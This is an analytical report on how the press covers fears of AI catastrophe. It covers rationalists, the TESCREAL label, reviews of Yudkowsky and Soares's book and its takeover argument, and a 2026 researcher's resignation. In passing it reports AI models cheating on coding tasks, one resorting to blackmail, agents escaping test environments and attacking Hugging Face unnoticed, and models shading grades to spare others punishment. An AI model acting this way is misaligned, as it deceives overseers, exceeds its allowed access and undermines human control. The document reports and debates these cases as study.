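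A writer at SFist, a San Francisco news site, thought Metz had been too kind, complaining that he had profiled a movement with "arguably cult-y" ways and left out the Zizians, "the probably actual cult" that came out of it. The writer wondered, without offering evidence, whether somebody had asked the *Times* for a favour, but admitted that the paper had covered the Zizians thoroughly a month earlier. A paragraph about them in the profile would still have been fair. Anna Salamon, who runs the Center for Applied Rationality, a group close to Yudkowsky's, has said that Ziz manipulated vulnerable and isolated people. According to SFist, she has also admitted that rationalist meetups were an unwitting breeding ground for such a cult. Yudkowsky told the *Times* that early rationalists had deliberately tolerated weird people, and that some of those turned out to be "genuinely crazy".

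When Metz asked Taylor in October why the community kept producing extremists, she said that around 2016 and 2017 people talked about modifying their own minds for a special mission to save the world. She recalled one of the leading figures telling her that humanity would have no chance without Yudkowsky personally. People who think they have found the most important thing in the world, and that almost everybody else is ignoring it, may do terrible things for its sake. Safety researchers have reason to take this danger more seriously than anyone else.

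But the Zizians are weak evidence about fear of AI. The dead were a landlord, a couple, a border agent and two of the group's own members, and the group held extreme views about veganism and believed that the two halves of a brain can be separate people. A more relevant case is the 2026 attack on Altman's home, which Religion News Service described in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*. Somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate before sunrise. The 20-year-old suspect had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness.

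The investor Marc Andreessen wrote on X the same day that the preachers of "an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson. Yudkowsky condemned such attacks and insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". Andreessen has invested in the industry that Yudkowsky wants to shut down, but his complaint about responsibility still deserves an answer. The complaint has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, because a true warning can also inspire violence.

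### One name for seven beliefs

The most ambitious version of the religious comparison comes from the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who introduced the term TESCREAL in 2023. The letters stand for seven overlapping beliefs:

- transhumanism, which aims to overcome the limits of the human body and lifespan through technology;
- extropianism, a movement of the 1990s that discussed uploading minds and settling other planets;
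- singularitarianism, the belief that the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence will be good and that people should help to bring it about;
- cosmism, which expects humans to merge with technology;
- rationalism;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, which treats improving the very long-term future as a key moral priority.

Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion" that has shaped every major AI company. It promises immortality, a paradise in space and, for people who have their bodies frozen, resurrection. Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, then became a transhumanist and wrote alongside some of the movement's best-known figures. Torres now describes themself as an "ardent apostate", so the account draws on both inside knowledge and a long-standing dispute with the movement.

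The term explains some history. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI, and Anthropic's early money came from backers connected with effective altruism. Critics of the industry have welcomed the term, one of the few things on which they agree with Andreessen. According to the Japanese columnist yomoyomo, the media critic Jeff Jarvis praises Torres and Gebru because he thinks the press has failed to examine the unhealthy, cult-like beliefs of the people who run the industry. The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley* used the term to explain Metz's article and also mentioned the Manson Family.

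Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether it is polemical is a matter of opinion, and that there is good reason to be upset about a powerful movement that is often racist. Brennan objected to being grouped with Andreessen, who expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make everyone immortal.

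Brennan's objection is the more damaging, because readers can't predict what people will do from a label that covers both those who want to stop AI and those who want to speed it up. Torres answers that the two groups are a quarrelling family who want the same spacefaring future and differ mainly about timing. Brennan partly agrees, saying that the people Lutherans hate most are other kinds of Lutheran. But the disagreement about timing is most of what matters to anyone deciding whether to regulate AI companies.

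The TESCREAL critique is also a weak argument against fears of catastrophe, since Torres shares many of them. Torres believes that trying to build this utopia will end in human extinction, and that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would sideline and eliminate our species. Torres's reasons differ from Yudkowsky's, but nobody can use this account of Silicon Valley's religion to show that the companies' work is safe.

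### What the sociology of a group can tell a reader

Reporters who describe a movement's habits help readers judge how much weight to give its members' agreement. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a careful person is twice as likely to fear AI catastrophe if the danger is real as if it isn't. Five people who reached that view separately would multiply the odds of danger by 32, because each doubles them. If all five got it from the same essays and friends, their agreement might count for little more than one opinion. So it is useful to know that Coxon spent his formative years among London rationalists, as Talking Points Memo mentioned in *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. It also helps to know that Hinton did not come out of that circle.

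Scepticism about the risk can also be explained socially. Krueger has said that his fellow AI researchers ignored the risk for cultural reasons, and reporters pick up opinions from one another too. If a social explanation were enough to refute a belief, these explanations would refute the scepticism as well.

Religious language becomes a substitute for an answer when a writer uses it to describe why people believe something instead of what they do. A reader can check whether the Solstice resembles a church service by reading about the choir and the dimmed lights. Metz's "argument based on faith" is a claim about the evidence, and he would have had to look at the evidence to support it. Epstein did something similar in the *Times* when he said that cultish religions get people to ignore present problems and attend to "some fantastical future". The two sides' dispute is over whether that future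 is fantastical.

The writer at Talking Points Memo was ruder than Metz but kept the two questions apart. The writer called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism "absurd and nonsensical", and said that the number of AI doomers from that world "gives me a lot of pause". But the writer added that nobody can conclude from the absurdity of these ideas that "AI is fine".

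Metz took up the religious comparison again on 26 May 2026, in an article about Pope Leo's warnings on AI that New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026) quotes at length. The comparison is easier to defend in this article because his subjects make it themselves. Jeremy Nixon, a founder of a San Francisco house where many early OpenAI and Anthropic researchers met, told him AI was "something analogous to the Second Coming". Rayan Krishnan, who runs a company that tests AI systems, said people there talk of building "a machine God" and are not joking. But these are the hopes of people who want to build the technology, so they are weak evidence of why others fear it.

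Davis had worried in October that Metz's book would be only about weird people in a doomsday cult pulling strings in Silicon Valley. Davis thought that part was true but believed the danger was real, and wanted the book to explain why. Metz said, "The book is different."

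## Did reviewers of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" answer its argument?

While Davis was pressing Metz to explain why rationalists fear AI, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their own explanation, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on 16 September 2025. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded. The book is a good test of the complaint about the press because many people reviewed the same 233-page book that autumn, and a reviewer's job is to say whether an argument works. Barnett and colleagues complain that the safety community has no standard argument, but they grant that this book comes closer to one than anything else.

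### What the book argues

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The fullest outline of their reasoning is by Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security site Lawfare. It comes down to seven steps:

1. Companies will build superintelligence at some point unless somebody stops them. Physics allows it, the profits would be huge, and AI systems can help to design better ones.
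2. Developers grow these systems and do not design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the output is good, and nobody can read the numbers and tell how the system will behave.
3. A system that has learned to succeed will act as if it wants things, in the way that a chess program defends its queen.
4. It will not want what its makers intended. Evolution favoured people who had children, and people went on to invent contraception.
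5. Keeping people alive is not the best way to achieve a strange aim, so everyone would die as a side effect. The system needs no malice.
6. People would lose the fight, like cavalry from 1825 against a modern army.
7. Developers could not learn from their mistakes, because their first failure with a system that can win would also be their last.

The authors therefore want a treaty to stop any research that could lead to superintelligence. It would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring, and governments would destroy data centres that broke the rules, by airstrike if necessary.

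Much of this is Carlsmith's argument with far more confidence. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, whereas Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. The title begins with "if", so it doesn't depend on companies succeeding. But somebody who is 98% sure of the title has to be about 99.7% sure, on average, of each of the other six steps, given the ones before. A critic who persuaded that person to lower three of them to 50% would remove the near-certainty but still leave roughly a one-in-eight chance that everyone dies.

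### Nine reviews compared

Several of the reviewers already knew the subject well. Hashim wrote *Book Review* for Transformer, his newsletter about AI. Kelsey Piper, who had argued with Metz about checking facts, wrote *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* for The Argument, a new opinion magazine. Collier, a rationalist who worries about superintelligence herself, wrote *More Was Possible*, a long and disappointed review, for the magazine Asterisk.

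The general press was mostly less patient. Two British political weeklies printed hostile reviews, Ball's *The end is nigh* (2025) in the Spectator and Watkins's *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (2025) in the New Statesman. The libertarian magazine Reason ran *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* is a shortened version of a Washington Post review.

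The entries in the table are judgements made for this report, and the nine reviews are a small, non-random sample. The table leaves out the reviews in the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *Atlantic*.

| Review | Core argument included? | Steps the reviewer contests | Attention to the authors' manner or community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus | Yes, at length | Wrong aims; people would lose; only one try | Very little |
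| The Argument | Yes, as five premises | A superintelligence must have long-term goals; waiting for more evidence is too risky | Little, apart from the poor editing |
| Collier | Yes | Only one try | Some, on the authors' failure to change their minds |
| Barnett and colleagues | Yes, with long quotations | Wrong aims; only one try | Some, comparing the method to theology |
| Reason | Yes, in a paragraph | Intelligence brings goals; people would lose | Some, on Yudkowsky's influence |
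| Transformer | Yes, in a paragraph | Strange aims would mean extermination | A lot, mostly on the prose |
| Ball | In part | Says the authors skip why safeguards fail and why people would die | A lot, on the parables and fan fiction |
| Las Vegas Review-Journal | In part | None | A lot, on the parables and LessWrong |
| Watkins | In a few sentences | None | Nearly the whole review |

Six of the nine reviewers state the argument and give a reason to reject part of it, so they disagree with the book rather than dismiss it. The three least detailed accounts all appeared in general newspapers and magazines, which fits the complaint. But how fully reviewers describe the argument seems to depend more on their knowledge than on their sympathy for the book. Barnett and colleagues are as hostile as any reviewer in the table, yet they quote the book at greater length than the reviewers who liked it.

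### What the general press made of it

Watkins comes closest to pure dismissal. He says that Yudkowsky "is not a serious person" and goes through his childhood, his fan fiction and his admirers. He mainly argues that Yudkowsky, whose brother Yehuda died in 2004 at the age of 19, has only ever been writing about death. He contrasts Yudkowsky with the French mystic Simone Weil, who saw accepting death as a way to approach God. This may be true of Yudkowsky, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about AI. Watkins admits that he can't tell readers whether AI will one day kill them all.

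He also thinks the authors have toned down Yudkowsky's opinions for airport book buyers, dropping nuclear strikes on data centres. But they have not toned them down much, because Reason's reviewer quotes their call for "conventional airstrikes" and notes that they accept the risk of nuclear war.

The *Washington Post* reviewer writes that the terrifying predictions "are not all equally convincing" but, at least in the shortened version of the review, doesn't name one that fails. The reviewer does explain that developers grow AI systems and that a superintelligence might have better uses for people's atoms, then ends by calling the authors "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored".

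Ball's charge is more specific. He thinks the book explains current AI well but skips the essential part, an explanation of why safeguards would inevitably fail and why people would necessarily die. As stated, this is wrong. Collier describes a whole chapter on why strange aims would lead an AI system to kill everyone, which answers five objections, and two more on why the existing plans for safe AI would fail. Ball could have said that these chapters didn't persuade him, as they didn't persuade her. He makes a better point about the treaty, which relies on nuclear powers trusting one another to bomb other countries' laboratories and might itself start a war that would kill everyone.

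The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) is a better example of a short, sceptical newspaper review. The reviewer sets the book's examples of ignored dangers, such as leaded petrol, against predictions of disaster that failed, including Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Casey Mock gave no such example when he said that nearly all the movement's forecasts were wrong. But the reviewer adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right, and warns readers about their own motives for wanting the argument to fail.

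The *New York Times* review caused the most anger. Simanaitis's *A.I. Primers* (2025) lists it as Stephen Marche's joint review of three books about AI. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, complained that the reviewer said the book fails to define "superintelligence" and "intelligence", and he cited the pages that define them, 4 and 20. The book does define both terms: Kraus quotes its definition of superintelligence, and Reason's reviewer quotes its definition of intelligence. If Adler reports the review accurately, the *Times* made a plain mistake.

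The political scientist Dave Karpf makes a similar criticism in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, a conversation about the book with Adam Becker, whose *Atlantic* review Karpf calls scathing. Karpf says the authors "can't define intelligence" and wave the problem away. But the book does define intelligence. A critic may think the definition is a bad one, and Reason's reviewer found a serious objection by examining it.

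### The best objections

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. Reason's reviewer says this builds the conclusion into the definition, because anything intelligent enough will then push the world around. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a journey without driving the car. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online notes that good prediction sometimes requires steering, since nobody can predict physics without running experiments. The reviewer answers that this only means systems that can't act will predict some things badly.

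The reviewer seems right about that. The reviewer's claim that engineers write the goal-setting parts of AI agents in ordinary software they can read is much less convincing. Developers also train models directly to carry out long tasks, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents took on intermediate goals that nobody had assigned.

Piper makes the same objection more simply. She thinks most intelligent people who disagree with Yudkowsky imagine a much better ChatGPT, which answers questions brilliantly and has no long-term aims of its own. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assumes that nobody could build such a system soon, and she says it barely argues for this assumption. She also points out that companies aren't settling for such a system, because they want AI employees that can act independently.

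Changing Lanes' *Book Review* also rejected the book because Yudkowsky and Soares never showed that a capable AI must come to want things. Its author later reposted the review with some evidence against this objection, an Anthropic experiment in which models seemed to prefer sparing others punishment. The models were asked to grade transcripts. When they learned that a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished, they gave good grades about 74% of the time. When a good grade would bring the punishment, and the models had no memory of the earlier exercise, they gave good grades 3% of the time.

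Barnett and colleagues attack the book's comparison with evolution, which it uses to argue that an AI system's aims will go wrong. Natural selection controls people's motives only loosely, because it can change only genes, and genes contain nothing of what a person learns in a lifetime. Gradient descent, the usual way to train AI, adjusts every number in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is closer to how a brain learns, and that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes.

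This is probably the strongest objection to the step about wrong aims. A defender can answer that developers control how a system behaves in training, and that different motives could produce the same behaviour there. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their notes that a chatbot's claim to be friendly is very little evidence that it is, because its makers trained it until it said so. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by this logic, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. But people trust the cookies because of long experience with coworkers, which they don't have with superintelligence.

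Barnett and colleagues do better with the examples in the authors' notes, which include a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", models that cheated on coding tasks, and a model that resorted to blackmail. The authors present these as signs of alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues point out that all of them are recognisably human. That undercuts the theory but is not very reassuring, since Hitler's motives were human too, and a superintelligence that shared them would be dangerous. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare.

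They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares explain each new fact afterwards and predict nothing in advance. It's reasonable to ask what the theory implies about current systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares are weakest on this question. A commenter under a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that nobody should accept only empirical evidence. That is true, but a theory without empirical evidence shouldn't make anyone 98% sure.

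Collier's main objection concerns how quickly AI will improve. MIRI's older writings describe an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system gets better at AI research, improves itself, and soon surpasses all of humanity. She says the book gives this idea only two sentences but depends on it, because the authors insist that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". She argues that if AI improves steadily, developers will get more than one shot, because each generation will resemble the last closely enough for them to apply what they learned from it. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and Einstein's, but it has spent years in that range.

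Kraus also sees no reason to expect a sharp divide between AI systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues give Microsoft as an example of something in between, because nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world.

Yudkowsky responded to an early version of Collier's essay by denying that his arguments depended on a fast takeoff. She printed the denial and said why she disagreed. MIRI's Max Harms later said that an intelligence explosion was not a key part of the institute's case, and that several powerful AI systems would make matters worse by leaving less room for error. The book's notes compare AI systems to captive dragons, which will roast their owners once mature, however slowly they grow.

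The notes give a better reply, that a system that cannot kill everyone operates under different conditions from one that can. A defender could add that a system too weak to win has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough, even if progress is slow. But slow progress would also make it more likely that some systems would try something too early, and that people would catch them and learn from it. The July attack on Hugging Face was the kind of early, visible failure one would expect on Collier's view, though OpenAI took about a week to notice it, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would expect.

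Kraus doubts that an AI system would win. He suggests that companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, and that cheap language models could read a powerful system's memory and emails for signs of a plot. Gary Marcus said in his review that the book's story of an AI takeover strings together one improbable event after another. Supporters of the book answer that the AI in the story tries many routes and keeps backups.

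Invented numbers can illustrate both descriptions. A plan with ten steps, each 90% likely to work, succeeds about 35% of the time. If there are ten separate plans, each 10% likely to work, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. The second figure assumes that the first failure doesn't put everybody on guard, but Marcus expects people to fight back. Piper accepts that people would lose, and compares their plans for containing a superintelligence to five-year-olds staging a cookie raid.

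### What the book's supporters complained of

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, collected responses in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* and *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He admired the book, though he would add "probably" to the title, and he calls confidence that superintelligence will turn out well "Obvious Nonsense". Adler's complaint about the *New York Times*, which appears in the first collection, is justified, but several of the other complaints are only partly justified.

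Mowshowitz says that Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* called the arguments fatally flawed without explaining why, except to dispute what "wanting" means. That objection matters because one step in the argument is that a machine can want things in the relevant sense. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers it with the example of a chess program, which defends its queen whether or not it has feelings.

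He also says that Marcus misread the book as predicting malice. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Marcus says the authors claim that any AI cleverer than people will "inevitably seek to eliminate all humans". This complaint is fair, since Collier, Piper, and Barnett and colleagues all understood that the deaths would be a side effect. Mowshowitz still praised the review, because Marcus began with eight points of agreement with the authors and didn't let his objections obscure them.

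He was harsher about Collier, whom he accused of arguing against a view nobody held. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, called her review one of the lowest-quality ones. That isn't a reasonable description, because her essay sets out MIRI's view, reports Yudkowsky's denial and explains why she doesn't accept it. Jeffrey Ladish, who also defended the authors, criticized her more narrowly. He thought Collier had not described their position as they would, but agreed with her that Yudkowsky had been wrong about the gap between the village idiot and Einstein. He said this gap might give people time to use AI systems that are not yet far beyond human ability to make later ones safe.

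David Manheim, another defender, wished that critics would spend less time on style and more on the thesis. His complaint applies to Hashim's review, because Hashim agrees that companies must stop at some point but then says the bigger problem is the "unbearably smug" writing. A reader commenting on the review asked which of the arguments he disputed. Hashim had raised one objection, that the book doesn't explain why people keep monkeys around if a superior intelligence would get rid of its inferiors. The reader replied that people have endangered more than half of primate species, often for timber and farmland.

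Many of the critics in Mowshowitz's second collection are not journalists. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, thought the book's comparisons with evolution were bad and its call for a ban was a distraction. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who also sits on a trust that helps to oversee Anthropic, said the book presented doom as a foregone conclusion. It doesn't, since its prediction depends on somebody building superhuman AI. Aella, a writer who admits to being biased in the authors' favour, compared such critics to scientists who respond to a warning about an asteroid by quibbling over its speed. The comparison fits critics who already agree that the asteroid is coming, but Barnett and colleagues do not.

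### A title that asks for it

Reviewers could hardly ignore the tone of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which says its title is not hyperbole. Nearly every chapter opens with a parable, and three chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that starts a plague. According to Barnett and colleagues, the chapter on why AI systems will have the wrong aims includes about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary company. Ball noticed that the sceptics in these stories tend to scoff at a wiser character shortly before dying horribly, which is a reasonable criticism of a book meant to persuade sceptics.

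People who fear AI made similar complaints about the writing. Piper found the book maddening because she had to reconstruct half of its argument, and she wished the authors had hired a better editor. So criticism of the writing isn't a sign that a reviewer dismisses the risk. Readers' tastes also differed, and the journalist Timothy Lee, who doubts the central argument, liked the opening chapters best.

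The authors' defenders reply that people who believe everyone will die should say so. The title is also easy to address fairly. The columnist Matthew Yglesias did so in a few sentences, saying he doubts superintelligence is imminent but agrees that releasing one with today's understanding would be profoundly dangerous. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* points out that the authors often limit the claim in the text to techniques like those available now.

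Kraus took the book's fictional scenario seriously as part of its argument. In it, an AI called Sable is clever enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but its makers do no real safety testing, and throughout a years-long plague nobody suspects that an AI caused it. Kraus found this implausible and took it as a sign that the authors sometimes assume society will sleepwalk into superintelligence. In their online notes, they acknowledge that public alarm may rise but doubt that it would help much.

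Watkins's review for Arc is largely about the authors' transhumanism, with which Watkins strongly disagreed. But Watkins also wrote that reviewing the book would have been pointless if it were advisable to dismiss the authors.

In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests why so many readers look for an excuse to stop listening. He says people hear many warnings that would change everything if true, and most sensible people assume each one is false until the evidence is overwhelming. In his view, this rule kept the world from overreacting to overpopulation even more than it did, but also left it unprepared for covid. He thinks the book might have done better to explain why the rule shouldn't apply to AI than to focus mostly on why an AI's aims would go wrong. He admits that he follows the rule himself when he hears that falling sperm counts will soon leave people unable to conceive.

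## Is the press in fact too credulous about AI catastrophe?

Yudkowsky and Soares took 233 pages to argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. A year later, a post on X gave a similar warning with very little of the argument, and it had more than 115 million views by the next day. Critics then complained that reporters had believed the warning too easily, the opposite of Hashim's complaint.

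### How one resignation became the news

Jacob Coxon, 27, had researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. He announced his resignation late on Tuesday 8 September 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quoted his charge that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

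Evan Hubinger, a leader of Anthropic's work on alignment, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon's main claim was about what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger's reply is good evidence that he was right about at least some of them. But Coxon was talking about the next three years or so, and Hubinger's estimate covered ten.

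The interviews began the next day. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton told the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and she answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Coxon also talked to *Wired*, *Time*, CNN, Fox News and *The Daily*, the *New York Times* podcast.

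Politicians reacted just as fast. Bernie Sanders and several leading Democrats shared Coxon's post, according to Althouse's *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (2026), a blog post about the *Washington Post*'s coverage. Sanders said on *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts were saying this. Some people on the right claimed, with "little evidence" according to the *Post*, that Coxon was a plant meant to scare lawmakers into restricting the industry. Althouse replied that little evidence must mean there was some. She also regretted that the subject was becoming a fight between left and right, as climate change had.

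Coxon acknowledged that he had revealed no secrets. An analysis in Fortune (2026) pointed to timing to explain why his post spread when earlier resignations had not. Hinton left Google in May 2023, before data centres were a political issue, and two senior researchers left OpenAI a year later to little public reaction. In February and March 2026, polls on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Coxon also credited timing, noting that AI systems had been escaping from their test environments all summer. His post could have spread for either reason even if his argument was no better than Hinton's.

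### "Wow. Oh my god."

The science writer Philip Ball thought Derbyshire's reaction was typical. He complained in Prospect that journalists had written a great deal about Coxon and Hubinger but hardly asked where their claims came from, assuming that people who make a technology must know best. He accepted that both men were sincere.

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, criticizes a CNN interview with Coxon. When CNN asked him how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had anything more, since anyone who followed the news could have told the same story.

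Safety researchers should want that follow-up question too. A good answer would have taken viewers through steps 3 and 4 of Carlsmith's argument by explaining why agents that cheat on a hacking test are a reason to worry about much more capable systems. Ball's other complaint, that no one seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at his number, is exaggerated. A writer at the political news site Talking Points Memo was asking about it within days of Coxon's post.

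Ball objects that viewers never hear about Hinton's claims on AI and consciousness, which cognitive scientists reject. That is a reason not to treat Hinton as an authority on everything, but the argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on AI being conscious. Ball also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames the July attack on OpenAI's poor security, and adds that the company's staff could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention. But they weren't paying attention for about a week, and that kind of neglect is one way people could lose control of an AI system.

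Ball took from Emily Bender the broader point that presenters are awed by industry insiders, whether cheerful or gloomy, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Bender lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In November, in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she said the media let people choose only between good super-machines and bad ones. She thinks the machines are a fantasy that helps to sell the product.

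Her point about expertise is a good one, and it is stronger when applied to each step of the argument separately. Coxon has trained AI models, so he is a useful witness on how well developers can control what a model learns and on how two rival companies behave. He has no special knowledge of whether people could regain control of a power grid or stop an engineered plague. The writer at Talking Points Memo also observed, crediting Marcus, that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields it would come from. A producer who took this seriously would invite a sceptical linguist and also someone like Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who studied whether nuclear weapons or pathogens could kill everyone.

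Bender is less convincing when she says that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story, in which AI is inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which would be pointless if superintelligence were inevitable.

The media critic Jeff Jarvis complained that news media "lap up" claims of superhuman power and treat the heads of AI companies as experts and even intellectuals. Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, quotes him in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story* and found the essay overstated and crude, but added that "it's not wrong". The complaint fits the week after Coxon's post, when Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within a year, but it doesn't fit Coxon, a junior researcher hardly anyone had heard of.

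### What reporters should have dug up

Other critics thought reporters had missed the real story, but they disagreed about what it was.

The technology writer Karl Bode is concerned about corporate power. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) said there was "zero evidence" that software was about to become sentient and kill everyone, and mocked the *New York Times* for presenting Coxon's resignation as a "rebellion" that would "change everything". He thinks doomsday talk exaggerates what the products can do and distances executives from their own decisions, and that newsrooms like it because it brings clicks without challenging the wealthy. He would rather they had reported that the Trump administration fired the people responsible for preparing the country for cyberattacks. That is a good suggestion, because the story is also relevant to anyone frightened by the July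 attack.

But Bode was careless about Coxon. The Coxon posts that he and others quote predict danger from superintelligence that companies are racing to build, and do not say that today's software is sentient. Bode mentions Coxon's four months at Anthropic but not his earlier years at OpenAI. He also complains that no journalist asked Coxon how he had voted, though the answer would have told readers nothing about AI.

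By then, people on the right had called Coxon a plant, and Bode, on the left, was angry that he had gone on Fox News and said Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China. Coxon also told Fox that he agreed with Trump that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed". The interviewer could have usefully asked him how he distinguishes exaggerated warnings of catastrophe from credible ones.

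Émile Torres (2026) complains in *The Media Is Failing Us*, published on 2 November, that journalists interview people such as Coxon, Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo without knowing the ideology behind the race to superintelligence. The essay lists seven questions that Torres thinks every reporter on the subject should be able to answer from memory. The first is about the meaning of TESCREAL, a label for seven beliefs common in Silicon Valley.

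The second question, on the meaning of "existential risk", is more useful to a reporter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Torres says it covers anything that would prevent a vast posthuman civilisation in space, so an existential catastrophe need not kill anybody. Torres thinks even a superintelligence that did exactly what its makers wanted would probably end the human species, by replacing it. An interviewer could therefore ask anyone who warns of existential risk whether human beings would still exist if everything went well. But the ambiguity doesn't affect Hubinger's estimate, because he wrote plainly about AI killing all humans.

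Torres says the AI companies were founded to bring about this utopia, and that profit became important only later. Bode thinks the warnings serve the companies' commercial interests, and Ball thinks many of the people who make them are sincere. A reporter who followed Bode's advice and looked for financial motives could miss the ideology, which Torres considers the urgent story. Knowing the ideology doesn't necessarily make a journalist more sceptical. Torres names Kelsey Piper and Shakeel Hashim among the few journalists who understand it, and both take the danger seriously.

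Nirit Weiss-Blatt was complaining that the press is too credulous about AI catastrophe before any of these writers wrote about Coxon. In Freethink, she argues that editors favour stories of doom because readers do. Early in 2023 the *New York Times* published a disturbing conversation between its columnist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's chatbot. It became one of the most-read stories in the paper's history, according to Microsoft's chief technology officer. A *Guardian* writer said that an article on the worst AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best.

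These examples are good evidence that newsrooms have an incentive to frighten people, but they don't show that the frightening stories were wrong. The word "worst" can also mean many things. Weiss-Blatt also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, which found that only 13% were about helpful uses of AI. The other 87% could include stories about exam cheating or job losses, so the figure is weak evidence of how often newspapers predicted the end of the world.

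Her main recommendation is that whenever a story raises fears of out-of-control AI, the reporter should ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. She suggests, for example, asking Dan Hendrycks, who organised the 2023 extinction statement, why he says that only the next generation of models worries him when he has lobbied for limits on earlier ones. That question is worth asking because it compares his claims with his record.

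But a reporter can answer all three of her standard questions and still leave out the argument. Cade Metz's 2025 article on the rationalists did this, and they complained. So giving more background on the people who issue the warnings, the usual remedy for credulity, can produce the kind of coverage that the other side calls dismissal.

Weiss-Blatt has since criticised a documentary, *The AI Doc*, on similar grounds. In Techdirt, she says it "sane-washes the loudest doomers" by leaving out their wilder opinions, and points out that Yudkowsky has called for airstrikes on rogue data centres. The complaint is fair, because a film that presents his forecast should also tell viewers what he wants governments to do about it.

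### Journalists on their own coverage

Journalists soon examined their own part in the affair. *On the Media*, WNYC's radio programme about the press, devoted its 19 September episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, to what it called a "feverish debate". Three days later the Irish Times published *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026) under the line that media coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". The same newspaper had just published *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, in which O'Connell (2026) considers such predictions part of a hype cycle that feeds the industry's need for capital.

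Some of the reasons are ordinary. Felix Simon, who studies news at the Oxford Internet Institute, says in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that reporters tend to accept AI developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Charlie Warzel of the *Atlantic* describes a "swarming effect", in which journalists think the whole world is talking about something because their own social media feeds are. Coxon's post was well suited to this effect because its view count was itself news.

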